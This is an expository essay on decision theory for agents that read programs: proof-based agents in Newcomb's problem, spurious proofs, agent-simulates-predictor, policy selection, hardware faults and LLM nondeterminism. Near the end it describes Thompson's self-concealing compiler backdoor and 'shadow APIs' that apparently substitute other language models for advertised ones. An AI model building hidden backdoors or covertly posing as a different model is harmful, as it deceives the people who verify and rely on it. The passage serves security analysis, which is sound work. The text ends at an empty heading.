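When CupodBot plays DupocBot in S, *s* is zero at every budget. Critch and colleagues see an advantage in such failures, because DupocBot rewards only cooperation that is easy to verify. CupodBot and CooperateBot both cooperate with DupocBot, but an author who submits CupodBot gets −1 and one who submits CooperateBot gets 2.

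## Newcomb's problem for an agent that reads the program of its world

DupocBot and its relatives each follow a rule written for one game. An agent meant for many problems, including ones its author never considered, has to work out for itself what its acts lead to. It can do this by proof if it has a complete description of its situation. Wei Dai's world program, introduced in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), is such a description. For Newcomb's problem, it is:

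```
world():
    forecast = agent()
    if forecast == "one box":   opaque = 1,000,000
    else:                       opaque = 0
    choice = agent()
    if choice == "one box":     return opaque
    else:                       return opaque + 1,000
```

Unlike the earlier procedure `play`, which accepted any agent as input, `world` has one particular agent built in. It therefore takes no input and returns a single number. The agent has the source code of both `world` and itself, and its task is to make that number as high as possible.

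Since everything here is deterministic, `agent()` has only one possible output, and it isn't obvious what it means to ask what the payoff would be if it returned something else. Vladimir Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, gave an answer in terms of proofs. His agent works like this:

```
agent():
    for every proof of at most k symbols:
        if it proves "agent() == a implies world() == u":   record (a, u)
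    return the act a recorded with the highest u
```

The number *k* is the agent's proof budget. Slepnev pointed out that anyone could write this program in an ordinary programming language, though trying every proof makes it completely impractical.

### Why the agent takes one box

Two statements follow from the text of `world`, without any need to look inside `agent`:

1. If `agent()` returns "one box", the forecast and the choice are both "one box", so the opaque box is full and `world` returns $1,000,000.
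2. If `agent()` returns "two boxes", the forecast and the choice are both "two boxes", so the opaque box is empty and `world` returns $1,000.

With a large enough budget, the agent finds both proofs. It will then take one box unless it also finds a proof that two-boxing pays at least $1,000,000. Suppose it found one and took both boxes. The condition "`agent()` returns two boxes" would then be true, so in a sound proof system the payoff would be at least $1,000,000. But `world` pays a two-boxer $1,000, so a sound system has no such proof, and the agent takes one box.

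The second statement is true simply because the agent doesn't take two boxes, which makes its "if" part false. "If the agent takes two boxes, it gets $1,001,000" is true for the same reason, but it doesn't mislead the agent, which can't prove it within its budget. Suppose the agent found a proof that it would not two-box, with room in the budget for one more line. That line could turn the proof into one that two-boxing pays $1,001,000. The agent would then two-box, and the first proof would have been wrong. So no proof of the agent's choice can be that short. PA can prove the choice by writing out the agent's whole run, but that proof is far too long. The argument in the previous paragraph is short, but it assumes that PA is sound, and PA can't prove even its own consistency.

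A simpler method uses no proofs. The agent could replace each call to `agent()` in `world` with "one box", run the result, do the same with "two boxes", and return whichever paid more. When a commenter raised this, Slepnev conceded that proofs add little in such a simple case. They help when the predictor runs a rewritten version of the agent, `agent2()`, that reaches the same answer by different steps. Substitution would then change the agent's choice but not the forecast, so it would favour two-boxing. An agent that can prove the two programs always agree can still prove both statements above. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, count this as an advantage of searching for proofs, since nobody has to tell the agent where it occurs in the world program. In a Prisoner's Dilemma against its own copy, such an agent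 finds no proof that any act yields 3 but finds one that cooperating yields 2, so it cooperates.

### Spurious proofs

Slepnev's agent compares all the payoffs it can prove within its budget. An agent that accepts the first payoff it can prove for each act may choose badly, since it may be able to prove that payoff only because it doesn't take the act. Such a proof is called spurious, although it is valid. Benja Fallenstein first pointed out this danger.

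Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, studied an agent that goes down a list of possible payoffs for each act and keeps the first one that PA can prove follows from the act. (UDT stands for updateless decision theory, as Wei Dai's proposal came to be called.) The agent then takes the act with the highest payoff kept. It has a halting oracle, an imaginary device that immediately reveals whether a statement has a proof, so no search goes on forever.

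Suppose the agent's lists come from the usual payoff table for Newcomb's problem, with the lowest payoff first. For one-boxing the list is $0, then $1,000,000. For two-boxing it is $1,000, then $1,001,000. Let *T* be the statement that the agent takes two boxes.

1. Suppose PA proves *T*. Then PA also proves that the agent doesn't take one box.
2. PA therefore proves "if the agent takes one box, it gets $0", because the first part is false.
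3. Since $0 is the first payoff on the list for one-boxing, the agent keeps $0.
4. The first payoff on the list for two-boxing is $1,000, which has a genuine proof, so the agent keeps $1,000.
5. The agent takes two boxes, because $1,000 is more than $0. So if PA proves *T*, then *T* is true.

These steps can be carried out within PA, so by Löb's theorem PA proves *T*. The agent therefore takes both boxes and gets $1,000, without ever believing anything false. Step 3 requires the agent to know the order of its own search, since otherwise it couldn't conclude from the existence of a proof that it would use that proof.

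In Benson-Tilsen's example, known as the 5-and-10 problem, one act yields 5 and another yields 10. The agent proves that taking the 10 would yield 0, so it takes the 5.

In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), Slepnev gave a version in which the agent receives its proofs from another program. Act 1 pays 5 and any other act pays 10. The agent takes an act if it receives a valid proof that the act is best. The other program looks only for a proof of the statement that act 1 pays 5 and every other act pays at most 5. If such a proof exists, the program finds it and the agent takes act 1, which makes the statement true. By Löb's theorem, the proof does exist, so the agent gets 5.

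Here someone designed the supplier to mislead the agent, but a harmless-looking design can have the same effect. Slepnev considered a world that does a long calculation before paying out the 10. The genuine proof that the other act pays 10 has to work through this calculation, while the spurious proof can skip it and be short. An agent that starts with the acts likely to have short proofs may then find the spurious one first. If the long calculation ended in a payoff of 0, the same spurious proof would lead the agent to the right act for the wrong reason.

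### Remedies for spurious proofs

Vladimir Nesov proposed a rule, known as "playing chicken with the universe", that Slepnev reported in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011). Before considering payoffs, the agent checks whether PA proves that it will not take some act. If so, it takes that act immediately. If PA is sound, no such proof exists, because the agent would make its conclusion false. This also rules out spurious proofs about payoffs. A proof that one-boxing pays $0, combined with the genuine proof that it pays $1,000,000, would prove that the agent doesn't one-box. An agent that follows the rule resembles the contrary program, but it acts against proofs about itself instead of forecasts.

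Searching from the highest payoff down has the same effect. In the example above, the agent would start with $1,000,000 for one-boxing, which has a genuine proof, and with $1,001,000 for two-boxing. PA could prove the two-boxing payoff only by proving that the agent doesn't two-box, but the agent would then two-box, contradicting the proof. So there is no such proof, and the agent takes one box. Benson-Tilsen proved that, for agents of this type, starting every list at the highest possible payoff is the only order that guarantees the best act whatever the true payoffs are.

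Both remedies have drawbacks. Playing chicken works by limiting what the agent can know about itself, and Benson-Tilsen wasn't sure that an agent able to rewrite its own code would keep the rule. Both also rely on the halting oracle, which no real computer has. Soares and Fallenstein accept this in a definition of the best act, but they object more seriously that the method gives wrong answers about any agent other than itself. Suppose we apply it to a program that always takes one box. PA easily proves that this program doesn't take two boxes, and hence that if it did, it would get $1,001,000. The method therefore selects two-boxing as the best act. When the method is applied to itself, acting on such a proof would refute it, but a different program keeps one-boxing whatever the method selects.

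Most realistic situations also don't allow proofs of an exact payoff. Replacing proofs with probabilities brings back the same trouble, because an agent that is certain it won't take an act has to work out what follows from an event of probability zero. A commenter on Slepnev's 2010 post observed that rewarding the agent's source of probabilities for accuracy doesn't help much either. In the commenter's example, adapted here to Newcomb's problem, an agent gives 99% probability to each of two statements: "if I take one box, I get $0" and "if I take two boxes, I get $1,000". The agent takes two boxes, and both statements turn out to be true.

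*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a world where genuine proofs can't be recognised by being short. Act 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and act 2 pays 5. The agent takes act 1 only if PA proves that act 1 pays 10. PA has a short proof that act 1 pays 0. If the agent takes act 1, it must have found a proof that act 1 pays 10. PA can also confirm that the agent takes act 1, so PA proves that the payoff is 10, and hence that PA is consistent. But PA can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent, so the payoff is 0. The agent therefore takes act 2 and gets 5. Yet PA is consistent, as nearly all logicians believe, so intuitively act 1 would have paid 10.

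### An agent that can work out the forecast

In the world program above, the forecast comes from running the agent. But a predictor may have much less computing power than the agent and still be right, just as a person who can't calculate as far ahead as a chess program can be sure that it will play a checkmate in one move. The AI researcher Gary Drescher noticed that the agent's extra power can then leave it worse off, in the problem called "agent simulates predictor".

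Once the agent has run the predictor and learned the forecast, it takes both boxes, since that pays $1,000 more either way. The predictor can't run the agent, but it can work out that an agent of this kind will take both boxes whatever the forecast is, so it leaves the opaque box empty and the agent gets $1,000. A weaker agent that couldn't run the predictor might have reasoned that the forecast would match its choice, taken only the opaque box, and received $1,000,000.

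The same thing can happen in bargaining. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a game of Slepnev's in which a human faces an agent that can simulate the human completely. Each writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number they wrote. Otherwise both receive nothing. A human who understands the agent can write 9. The agent simulates this, finds that its best reply is 1, and writes that.

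### Two formal versions

Slepnev also devised a formal model of the problem, which orthonormal set out in 2015 on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for technical research related to LessWrong. The world program now calls a separate predictor:

```
world():
    if predictor() == "one box":   opaque = 1,000,000
    else:                          opaque = 0
    if agent() == "one box":       return opaque
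    else:                          return opaque + 1,000
```

The predictor searches for a proof that the agent takes one box or a proof that it takes two, and fills the opaque box only if it finds a proof of one-boxing. The agent searches for a proof that some act pays $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0, and performs the act named in the first proof it finds. If it finds none, it takes both boxes.

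In the model, one program looks for proofs in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, but its search is limited. The other uses Peano arithmetic (PA), which ZFC can prove sound, and can search through proofs of any length.

Both versions rely on a short ZFC proof that any program certain to stop within a known number of steps returns "one box" if and only if PA proves that it does. If PA proves that the program returns "one box", then it does, because ZFC proves that PA is sound. If the program returns "one box", then writing out its run line by line gives a PA proof that it does.

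In the first version, the agent uses ZFC with a limited budget and the predictor uses PA without a limit.

1. The agent stops within a known time, so ZFC proves that it takes one box if and only if PA proves that it does.
2. The predictor fills the box if and only if PA proves that the agent takes one box. ZFC therefore proves that one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing pays $1,000.
3. The agent first looks for a proof that some act pays $1,001,000. It finds none, because it would act on the proof and show it to be wrong.
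4. It next finds the proof that one-boxing pays $1,000,000, and takes one box.
5. PA can prove this by writing out the agent's run, so the predictor finds a proof and fills the box.

The agent gets $1,000,000. It never calculates the forecast, since that would mean following a search longer than its own, but it can prove that the forecast will be right.

Now exchange the two systems, so that the agent uses PA without a limit and the predictor uses ZFC with a limited budget.

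1. The predictor stops within a known time, so PA can prove what it forecasts by writing out its run.
2. If the forecast is one-boxing, PA proves that the box is full and that two-boxing pays $1,001,000. The agent finds this proof first and takes both boxes.
3. If the forecast is two-boxing, PA proves that the box is empty, so that two-boxing pays $1,000 and one-boxing pays $0. The agent again takes both.
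4. ZFC can prove that the agent takes both boxes in either case. The proof is short, so the predictor finds it and leaves the box empty.

| | Agent trusts predictor | Agent simulates predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's search | ZFC, limited budget | PA, no limit |
| Predictor's search | PA, no limit | ZFC, limited budget |
| What the agent can prove | The forecast will match its choice | What the forecast is |
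| Agent's choice | One box | Two boxes |
| Forecast | Correct | Correct |
| Payoff | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

The predictor is right in both versions, so its accuracy can't explain the difference of $999,000. The difference depends on whether the agent knows only that the forecast will match whatever it chooses, as in the first version, or knows the forecast itself, as in the second. Neal requires the predictor's accuracy to stay the same given everything the agent knows, and the second version fails this condition. Once the agent has calculated that the box is empty, its chance of getting a million dollars by one-boxing is zero, however good the predictor's record.

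The result also holds when neither search has a limit. *Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles*, which orthonormal wrote up from an idea of Jessica Taylor's, gives one program a halting oracle for ZFC. It gives the other a stronger oracle for PA plus, as axioms, every true statement that some checkable property holds for all whole numbers. The agent again takes one box when it has the ZFC oracle and the predictor has the stronger one, and takes both boxes when they swap oracles.

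### Whether the agent is right to take both boxes

One might defend the agent in the second version on the grounds that it uses PA, which can't prove that ZFC is consistent. For all the agent can prove, the predictor's axioms are inconsistent and its forecasts have nothing to do with the truth. An agent with no reason to expect an accuracy above 0.5005 does better to take both boxes, according to both evidential and causal decision theory.

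This is a good defence of an agent that can neither calculate the forecast nor vouch for it. But the agent here would miss out on the million even if it trusted the predictor. Suppose its system had further axioms stating that whatever ZFC proves about programs is true, which would give it every reason to trust the predictor. If the predictor had proved that the agent would take one box, the agent would calculate that the opaque box was full and take both, so the predictor would have proved something false. Since we assume ZFC is sound, the predictor has no such proof and leaves the box empty. The agent calculates this too, takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

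It is also hard to attribute the loss to computing power alone, because a powerful agent doesn't have to run the predictor. A program whose only line is `return "one box"` gets $1,000,000 however fast its computer is. Slepnev's agent loses because it has no rule for ignoring a proof it has found. It may even be able to prove that acting on long proofs leads to $1,000, but by then it has also found the long proofs, and it takes the action for which they prove the highest payoff.

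### Choosing a policy before calculating the forecast

The agent would avoid the trap if it decided how to respond to each possible forecast before working out the actual one. A rule that assigns an act to each possible observation is called a policy. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) explains the advantage of choosing policies with a case of blackmail. A researcher who has read a wealthy agent's source code can release a computer virus that will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the agent pays the researcher $100 million. The researcher will release it only if confident that the agent would pay. An agent that waits until the virus is out and then picks the cheaper act will pay, so the researcher releases it. An agent that follows the best policy would refuse to pay, so the researcher doesn't release the virus.

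In Drescher's problem, the agent observes the result of its own calculation, so it has to choose its policy before it has calculated much. It therefore needs a way to judge policies without proofs. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Abram Demski (2017) proposed using a logical inductor, a procedure that gives probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. The inductor works like a market in which simple programs bet on which statements will turn out true. The agent runs it for a short time and uses the rough probabilities to choose a policy, then runs it for much longer and applies the policy to the better probabilities.

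Demski's predictor has less computing time than the agent but enough to reproduce the short first stage, so it can work out which policy the agent will choose and base its forecast on that. At the first stage the agent doesn't yet know the forecast, but its rough probabilities associate one-boxing policies with full boxes. It therefore chooses to take one box, and it keeps to this later even though it could by then calculate exactly what the predictor did.

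The agent's best policy depends on how the predictor treats uncertainty. If the predictor fills the box whenever it gives one-boxing a probability of at least 95%, the agent does best by one-boxing just over 95% of the time. The box is then always full, and the occasional second box adds almost $50 on average. If the predictor instead puts in an amount proportional to its probability that the agent one-boxes, the expected payoff is the same as for an agent that tosses coins and faces a predictor that runs it once, so the agent does best by always one-boxing.

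Choosing a policy also handles the 5-and-10 problem, at least in the long run. Demski's agent occasionally tries a policy it doesn't favour, so if it mistakenly believes that taking the 10 is disastrous, it will eventually find evidence to the contrary.

Demski nevertheless calls the method a dirty trick, because it works only if the first stage has the right length, and the theory doesn't specify that length. If the stage is too long, the agent calculates the forecast before it has chosen a policy and takes both boxes. If it is too short, the agent commits to a policy using probabilities little better than noise. The guarantees apply only in the limit, as the agent faces versions of the problem with ever more computing time, and a shorter first stage slows progress towards that limit. The agent also can't use its later, better probabilities to change its policy unless the policy itself allows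 this.

Even with a well-chosen first stage, the agent can still find spurious proofs. In the Troll Bridge problem, the agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow the bridge up if the agent crosses only as an occasional experiment. Consider the statement "if the agent crosses, the bridge blows up". If this statement had a proof, the agent would expect crossing to destroy the bridge and would cross only as an experiment, so the troll would blow the bridge up. The statement is therefore true if it has a proof, and by Löb's theorem it has one. In Demski's sketch of the argument, an agent that starts out rightly confident that it can cross will eventually find this proof and stop crossing except as an experiment. Shortening the first stage only postpones this, because the stage has to keep growing for the agent to learn anything, and it eventually becomes long enough to include the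 proof.

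## The same problems on computers that make errors

Every result so far assumes that the computer does exactly what the source code specifies, but real computers occasionally make errors. A predictor may run the agent's program on the right input and get "one box", while a fault in the agent's computer makes the agent choose "two boxes". So no predictor on real hardware is perfect, not even for deterministic programs that finish within its time limit. Whether this matters depends on how often faults happen and how accurate the prediction has to be.

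### Flipped bits and defective processors

Suppose an agent records its choice as a single bit of memory, 0 for one box and 1 for two. If a particle from a cosmic ray flips that bit before the agent acts, the agent takes both boxes, although its program chose one. The particle usually leaves the memory undamaged, so the next run is normal. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) describes undetected errors from such temporary faults as comparatively rare on Earth, though they may matter more if companies build data centres in space.

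Defective processors are a bigger problem. A chip may have a manufacturing defect that the factory's tests missed, or it may wear out with use. It can then get a multiplication or a comparison wrong without crashing or reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at ByteDance in which a defective chip disrupted the training of a language model. Engineers started ten training runs from the same saved state. The first two went visibly wrong, the next two didn't, and several later ones went wrong at different steps.

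Such a chip may work perfectly under most conditions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in Processors for Mitigating its Effects* (2024), studied faulty processors at Alibaba Cloud. One processor failed a particular test only above 59°C, a normal working temperature, and days of testing below that produced no errors. Another had a defective core that failed only when the neighbouring cores were busy, because they heated it. So even if the predictor and the agent use the same chip, the predictor may run correctly while the chip is cool, and the agent may still run incorrectly an hour later because the chip has heated up.

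### What error correction misses

Error-correcting memory stores a few extra bits with each block of data, calculated from that data. When the computer reads the block, it checks whether the extra bits still match the data. The standard version can repair one flipped bit and detect two.

An error-correcting code protects data only after the computer has calculated the code's extra bits. If a defective processor adds 2 and 3 and gets 6, the memory calculates the extra bits for 6 and preserves the wrong answer. Wang and colleagues give this as a main reason error-correcting codes often miss processor faults. They also found errors that changed several bits at once, which can be more than the code can handle.

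Repeating the computation can catch wrong answers as well as damaged data. If two runs disagree, at least one is wrong, and a third run allows a majority vote. If each run independently gives the wrong answer with probability *f*, the majority is wrong with probability about 3*f*². For *f* = 0.001, that is about three in a million.

However, the runs may not be independent. A defect that reverses a yes-or-no answer every time will produce three matching wrong answers on the same chip. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is not a major concern for complex chips, because their internal state differs between runs. Using different machines is safer. Meta (2025) describes a method that repeats randomly chosen training steps on other computers and halts training if the results differ.

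The main obstacle is overhead. Mitra and colleagues estimate that duplicating a circuit and comparing the results adds over 100% to chip area and energy use. *On the Vulnerability of FHE Computation to Silent Data Corruption* (2026) concludes that error-correcting codes and repeated execution together still don't eliminate silent errors. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor that takes a vote also protects only its own forecast, because the agent's computer can still fail when it makes the real choice.

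### Fault rates in large fleets

The best measurements come from companies with enough computers to observe rare faults. Wang and colleagues report tests of more than a million processors in 28 data centres over 32 months, using 633 test programs from the chip manufacturer. They found silent errors in 361 processors per million. Rates for different chip designs ranged from 8 to 929 per million, and newer designs were no better. About 90% of the faulty processors failed a test before entering or re-entering service. The other 35 per million passed those tests but failed later ones.

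Google's rate is higher. Mitra and colleagues estimate that about 1,000 chips per million cause silent errors, ranging from 318 to 1,857 across 11 computing platforms. They regard these figures as lower bounds because further testing kept finding more bad chips. Meta also reports silent errors in about one device in a thousand, compared with one in a million for the bit flips that engineers used to worry about most.

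These figures count defective chips, not wrong answers. Mitra and colleagues measured how often known defective chips fail by running many test programs on two of the platforms. The median was 820,000 wrong outputs per billion chip-hours of checking, or about one every 1,200 hours. They tested defective machine-learning chips by putting checks into thousands of real training jobs, and found a similar median of 916,000.

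Defective chips differ widely in how often they make errors. When Wang and colleagues reran tests that a processor had already failed, the error rate ranged from one every 100 minutes to hundreds per minute. Zheng and colleagues replayed the calculations that had exposed faults in 23 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computation in training language models. Some GPUs gave a wrong result every time, while others did so as rarely as once in 100 million replays. Standard stress tests missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs, and about 40% of the faults appeared only after around a year of use.

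Google's figures give a rough fault rate for a single decision. If one chip in 1,000 is defective and a defective chip errs once every 1,200 hours, an hour's calculation on a randomly chosen chip goes wrong slightly less than once in a million times. Zheng and colleagues cite a 16,000-GPU training run at Meta that suggests a similar rate. Hardware failed about every 2.78 hours, and silent GPU errors caused 1.4% of the failures, which is one silent error every 199 hours across the cluster, or one per 3.2 million GPU-hours.

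Both estimates are probably too low. They leave out errors that nobody noticed, and a median gives no extra weight to the few chips that fail constantly. If we assume, much more pessimistically, that every defective chip gets every decision wrong, the fault rate is about 1 in 1,000.

### How much faults reduce the predictor's accuracy

Suppose the predictor would always be right on perfect hardware. Let *a* be the probability that the agent's computer fails during a decision, and *b* the probability that the predictor's computer fails. The forecast and the choice can differ only if at least one computer fails, so the error rate is at most *a* + *b*, even if the failures are related. If the failures are independent and each reverses the answer, the error rate is *a* + *b* − 2*ab*, because two reversals leave the forecast correct.

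Faults that both processors share may do even less damage. Wang and colleagues traced errors in two processors of the same design to what seemed to be the same instruction, which calculates an arctangent. If the agent and the predictor ran on those two processors and both made the same mistake, the prediction would still match the agent's choice.

The break-even error rate is 49.95% in Newcomb's problem and one third in the Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent that plays its forecast of the agent's move. The table treats *a* + *b* as the actual error rate.

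| Fault rate of each computer | Error rate | One-box | Two-box | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0002% | $999,998 | $1,002 | 1.999994 | 0.000006 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.2% | $998,000 | $3,000 | 1.994 | 0.006 |
| 1 in 10 | 20% | $800,000 | $201,000 | 1.4 | 0.6 |

A one-boxer loses only $2,000 on average even at the pessimistic fault rate of 1 in 1,000. Faults would have to be hundreds of times more common for two-boxing to be the better choice.

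Faults in the two computers have very different effects for a programmer deciding which agent to submit. A one-boxing program has an expected payoff of 1,000,000(1 − *b*) + 1,000*a*, where *b* is the probability of a fault in the predictor's computer and *a* is the probability of a fault in the agent's. A fault in the predictor's computer loses the million, but a fault in the agent's makes the agent take the extra $1,000 after the predictor has filled the box.

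### Which algorithm the agent is running

Computer faults create a further difficulty for functional decision theory. The agent supposes that it is determining the output of a decision procedure, but a faulty computer may not be running that procedure.

A 2009 LessWrong post raised this problem for timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's earlier version of the same idea. An agent believes it is running algorithm A1. A cosmic ray flips a bit, the program takes the wrong branch, and the computer is now running a slightly different algorithm, A2. The predictor's model still runs A1. If the agent reasons as though its choice determines the output of A1, it is mistaken, because its choice is now the output of A2.

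The post proposed adding a step to the theory's causal diagram. A "selector" determines which algorithm's output becomes the agent's choice, and the predictor's model has a selector of its own. Only the agent's selector is exposed to the cosmic ray:

```
agent's code ----------------> predictor's selector --> forecast --> box contents
agent's code + cosmic ray ---> agent's selector ------> choice

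box contents + choice -------> payoff
```

Both selectors pick from the same set of abstract algorithms, so the forecast and the choice match whenever they pick the same one. The agent considers each algorithm it might be running, works out what each act would lead to if it were that algorithm, and weights the results by the probability of being that algorithm:

value of an act = Σ P(the agent is running Aᵢ) × (payoff if Aᵢ outputs that act).

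In Newcomb's problem, let *p* be the probability that the agent is running A1. If it is, one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing pays $1,000, a difference of $999,000. If it is running A2, its choice has no connection with the forecast, and two-boxing pays $1,000 more. One-boxing is better when

999,000*p* > 1,000(1 − *p*), which gives *p* > 0.001.

So the agent should one-box unless it is more than 99.9% sure that a fault has changed its algorithm. This agrees with the break-even accuracy of 0.5005, which is the accuracy of a forecast that always matches the choice in 0.1% of cases and matches it half the time in the rest.

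A commenter called SilasBarta replied that the theory didn't need the extra step. Every item in a causal diagram of this kind already has an unstated error term for the outside influences that the diagram leaves out, such as a cosmic ray that changes the agent's choice. The diagram needs to show such an influence separately only when it affects two or more items. SilasBarta also thought the faults would be too rare to matter to a predictor whose only goal was to be right as often as possible.

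The post's author answered with a case in which a thousand other systems run or model A1 and another thousand run or model A2. The agent's choice is linked to the first thousand if it is running A1 and to the second thousand if it is running A2. An error term can represent a weaker link to the first group, but it doesn't represent the new link to the second.

SilasBarta's reply seems right for Newcomb's problem with one predictor and independent faults, because the error term and the selector lead to the same decision. The selector is useful when faults are related, as when two processors share a defective instruction, or when other systems also run the faulty version. In SilasBarta's own diagram, the agent chooses which algorithm to attempt, so it can prefer one that a fault is unlikely to make harmful.

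Separating the algorithm from the act also keeps an agent from wrongly concluding that two-boxing would pay $1,001,000. An agent that is certain its program one-boxes might conclude this because it could then take both boxes only through a fault, and the opaque box would almost certainly be full. But if the program accepts this argument, it also accepts it in the predictor's simulation, and the box is empty. An agent that takes both boxes because of its normal reasoning is still running A1, and gets $1,000.

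### Where faults multiply

The bound *a* + *b* uses the fault rate for a whole decision. If a program makes many calls to reach its decision, this rate can be much higher than the fault rate per call.

For example, when two copies of the ε-grounded FairBot play the Prisoner's Dilemma, they make an average of 1/ε calls, so with a fault rate of *f* per call, the expected number of faults is *f*/ε. Each call copies the answer of the call below it, so a single wrong answer passes to every call above it.

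Suppose a fault reverses a call's answer, and let *d* be the probability that a call wrongly returns "defect". The call below returns "defect" with probability *d*, but with probability ε there is no call below. Therefore

*d* = *f* + (1 − 2*f*)(1 − ε)*d*, so *d* = *f*/(ε + 2*f* − 2ε*f*).

When *f* is much smaller than ε, this is close to *f*/ε. When *f* is much larger, the faults reverse the answer so many times that *d* approaches one half.

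| Fault rate per call | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 8% | 33% |

Each player's expected payoff falls from 2 to 2 − 2*d*. A program's author therefore has a reason not to make ε too small, even though a smaller ε means losing less against programs that always defect. If half the opponents are copies and half always defect, the average loss is about *f*/ε + ε/2, which is lowest at ε = √(2*f*). With a fault rate *f* of one in a million, the best ε is about 0.0014.

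These calculations assume that faults in different calls are independent. In practice, most faults come from a few bad chips. If each chain runs on a single chip and one chip in 1,000 is defective, defects can spoil at most about one chain in 1,000, however long the chains are. Spreading a chain's calls over many chips makes it more likely that at least one of those chips is defective.

Storing and reusing results, as in the games with shared random numbers, reduces the number of calls that can fail. However, a wrong stored result will affect every later step that uses it.

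CliqueBot makes no calls, but changing one character of its text is enough to prevent mutual cooperation. If the change occurs in Column's file before either program reads it, both programs find a mismatch and defect, and each gets 0. If it occurs only in Row's copy of Column's text, Row defects while Column cooperates, so Row gets 3 and Column gets −1. This happens even if the changed character is in a comment, which the computer never executes.

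Programmers can guard against this with a checksum, a short number calculated from the text that will almost certainly change if the text does. But the computer can also miscalculate the checksum. Wang and colleagues describe a case in which a storage program kept reporting that users' data didn't match its checksums. After weeks of investigation, engineers found that a processor was sometimes calculating the checksums incorrectly. On that processor, a CliqueBot that compared checksums would sometimes defect against an exact copy of itself.

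Proof-based programs have a different weakness. A long search checks a huge number of candidate proofs, nearly all of them invalid, so a random fault is much more likely to make the program accept an invalid proof than reject a valid one. If DupocBot accepts an invalid proof, it could cooperate with a defector and get −1. The program can guard against this by rechecking the accepted proof on another computer, which takes little computation. Checking whether a fault made it miss a valid proof would require repeating the whole search.

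### Identical prompts with different answers

A computer that is working correctly can also give different answers to what looks like the same input. Computers usually store fractions and very large numbers to a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because the 0.1 is rounded off, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

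Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows how rounding errors can make a language model answer the same prompt differently. A server processes requests from several users together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. A different order can slightly change the rounded result, which can change which word the model ranks first. The rest of the answer may then differ too.

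Thinking Machines sent the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman to a Qwen3 model 1,000 times. The settings made the model always choose its top-ranked token, a word or part of a word, so there was no deliberate randomness. The model still produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

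Running the model once is a poor way to predict the exact text of its answer. The most common answer appeared only 78 times in 1,000, so if each run is a random draw from these answers, two runs match less than 8% of the time. But two runs agree 98.4% of the time on the choice between "Queens" and "New York City", which is well above the break-even accuracy for both Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma.

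The hardware is working correctly in these cases, and it produces the same output when given the same batch. The batch is an input that neither the user nor the predictor controls, like the time for the clock-reading agent. To predict the output, a predictor with the model's code and the prompt would also need to know what other users had sent to the server.

The known fix is to rewrite the model's basic operations so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With this change, all 1,000 answers were identical. The change also slows the model. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the better of two fixed versions. A predictor still has to use the same type of chip and the same software version as the agent, because a difference in either can change the rounding.

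## When the program that was read may not be the program that runs

Unlike machine faults, tampering happens when someone stands to gain from it. In Newcomb's problem, it can earn the agent's owner an extra $1,000. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who shows the opponent DupocBot but runs DefectBot can get 3 instead of the 2 they would have got by running DupocBot. In both cases, the prediction may be correct for the code that the predictor read.

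### Where the change can happen

The simplest way to run a different program from the one the predictor read is to replace the file after the inspection. Reading the original file more carefully doesn't help, because nothing in it is deceptive. The predictor has to control the file until the agent runs, or get evidence from the machine about which program it is running.

A change can also enter between the source code and the compiled file, or binary, that the computer runs. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, described how a compiler could do this. In his example, retold in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023), an altered C compiler adds a backdoor whenever it compiles Unix's login program. When it detects that it is compiling its own source code, it puts the alteration back, so the source code of both programs looks clean. In a passage quoted in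 Daring Fireball's *Ken Thompson* (2015), Thompson concludes that no scrutiny of source code protects people who run code they didn't write entirely themselves. The same trick could be hidden in any program that handles other programs, or in the instructions built into a chip, where it would be harder to find.

Such a compiler could turn the line `return "one box"` into a binary that takes two boxes. A predictor that searches for proofs about the source code would then wrongly predict one-boxing, while a predictor that ran the same binary would be right unless the binary could distinguish the test from the real game.

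When the agent runs on someone else's computer, the predictor may never see its program. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to pass requests on to well-known language models. They found 17 of these services in use in 187 academic papers, and tested eight models through three of them. In 11 of the 24 combinations, the answers failed a test that compares a model's responses with the known response patterns of other models, and in three more they were unusually far from the official model's. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's own service and about 37% through the three shadow APIs. Zhang and colleagues treat a failed test as evidence of substitution, not as proof of which model answered or of intent to deceive.

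### What each check has to trust

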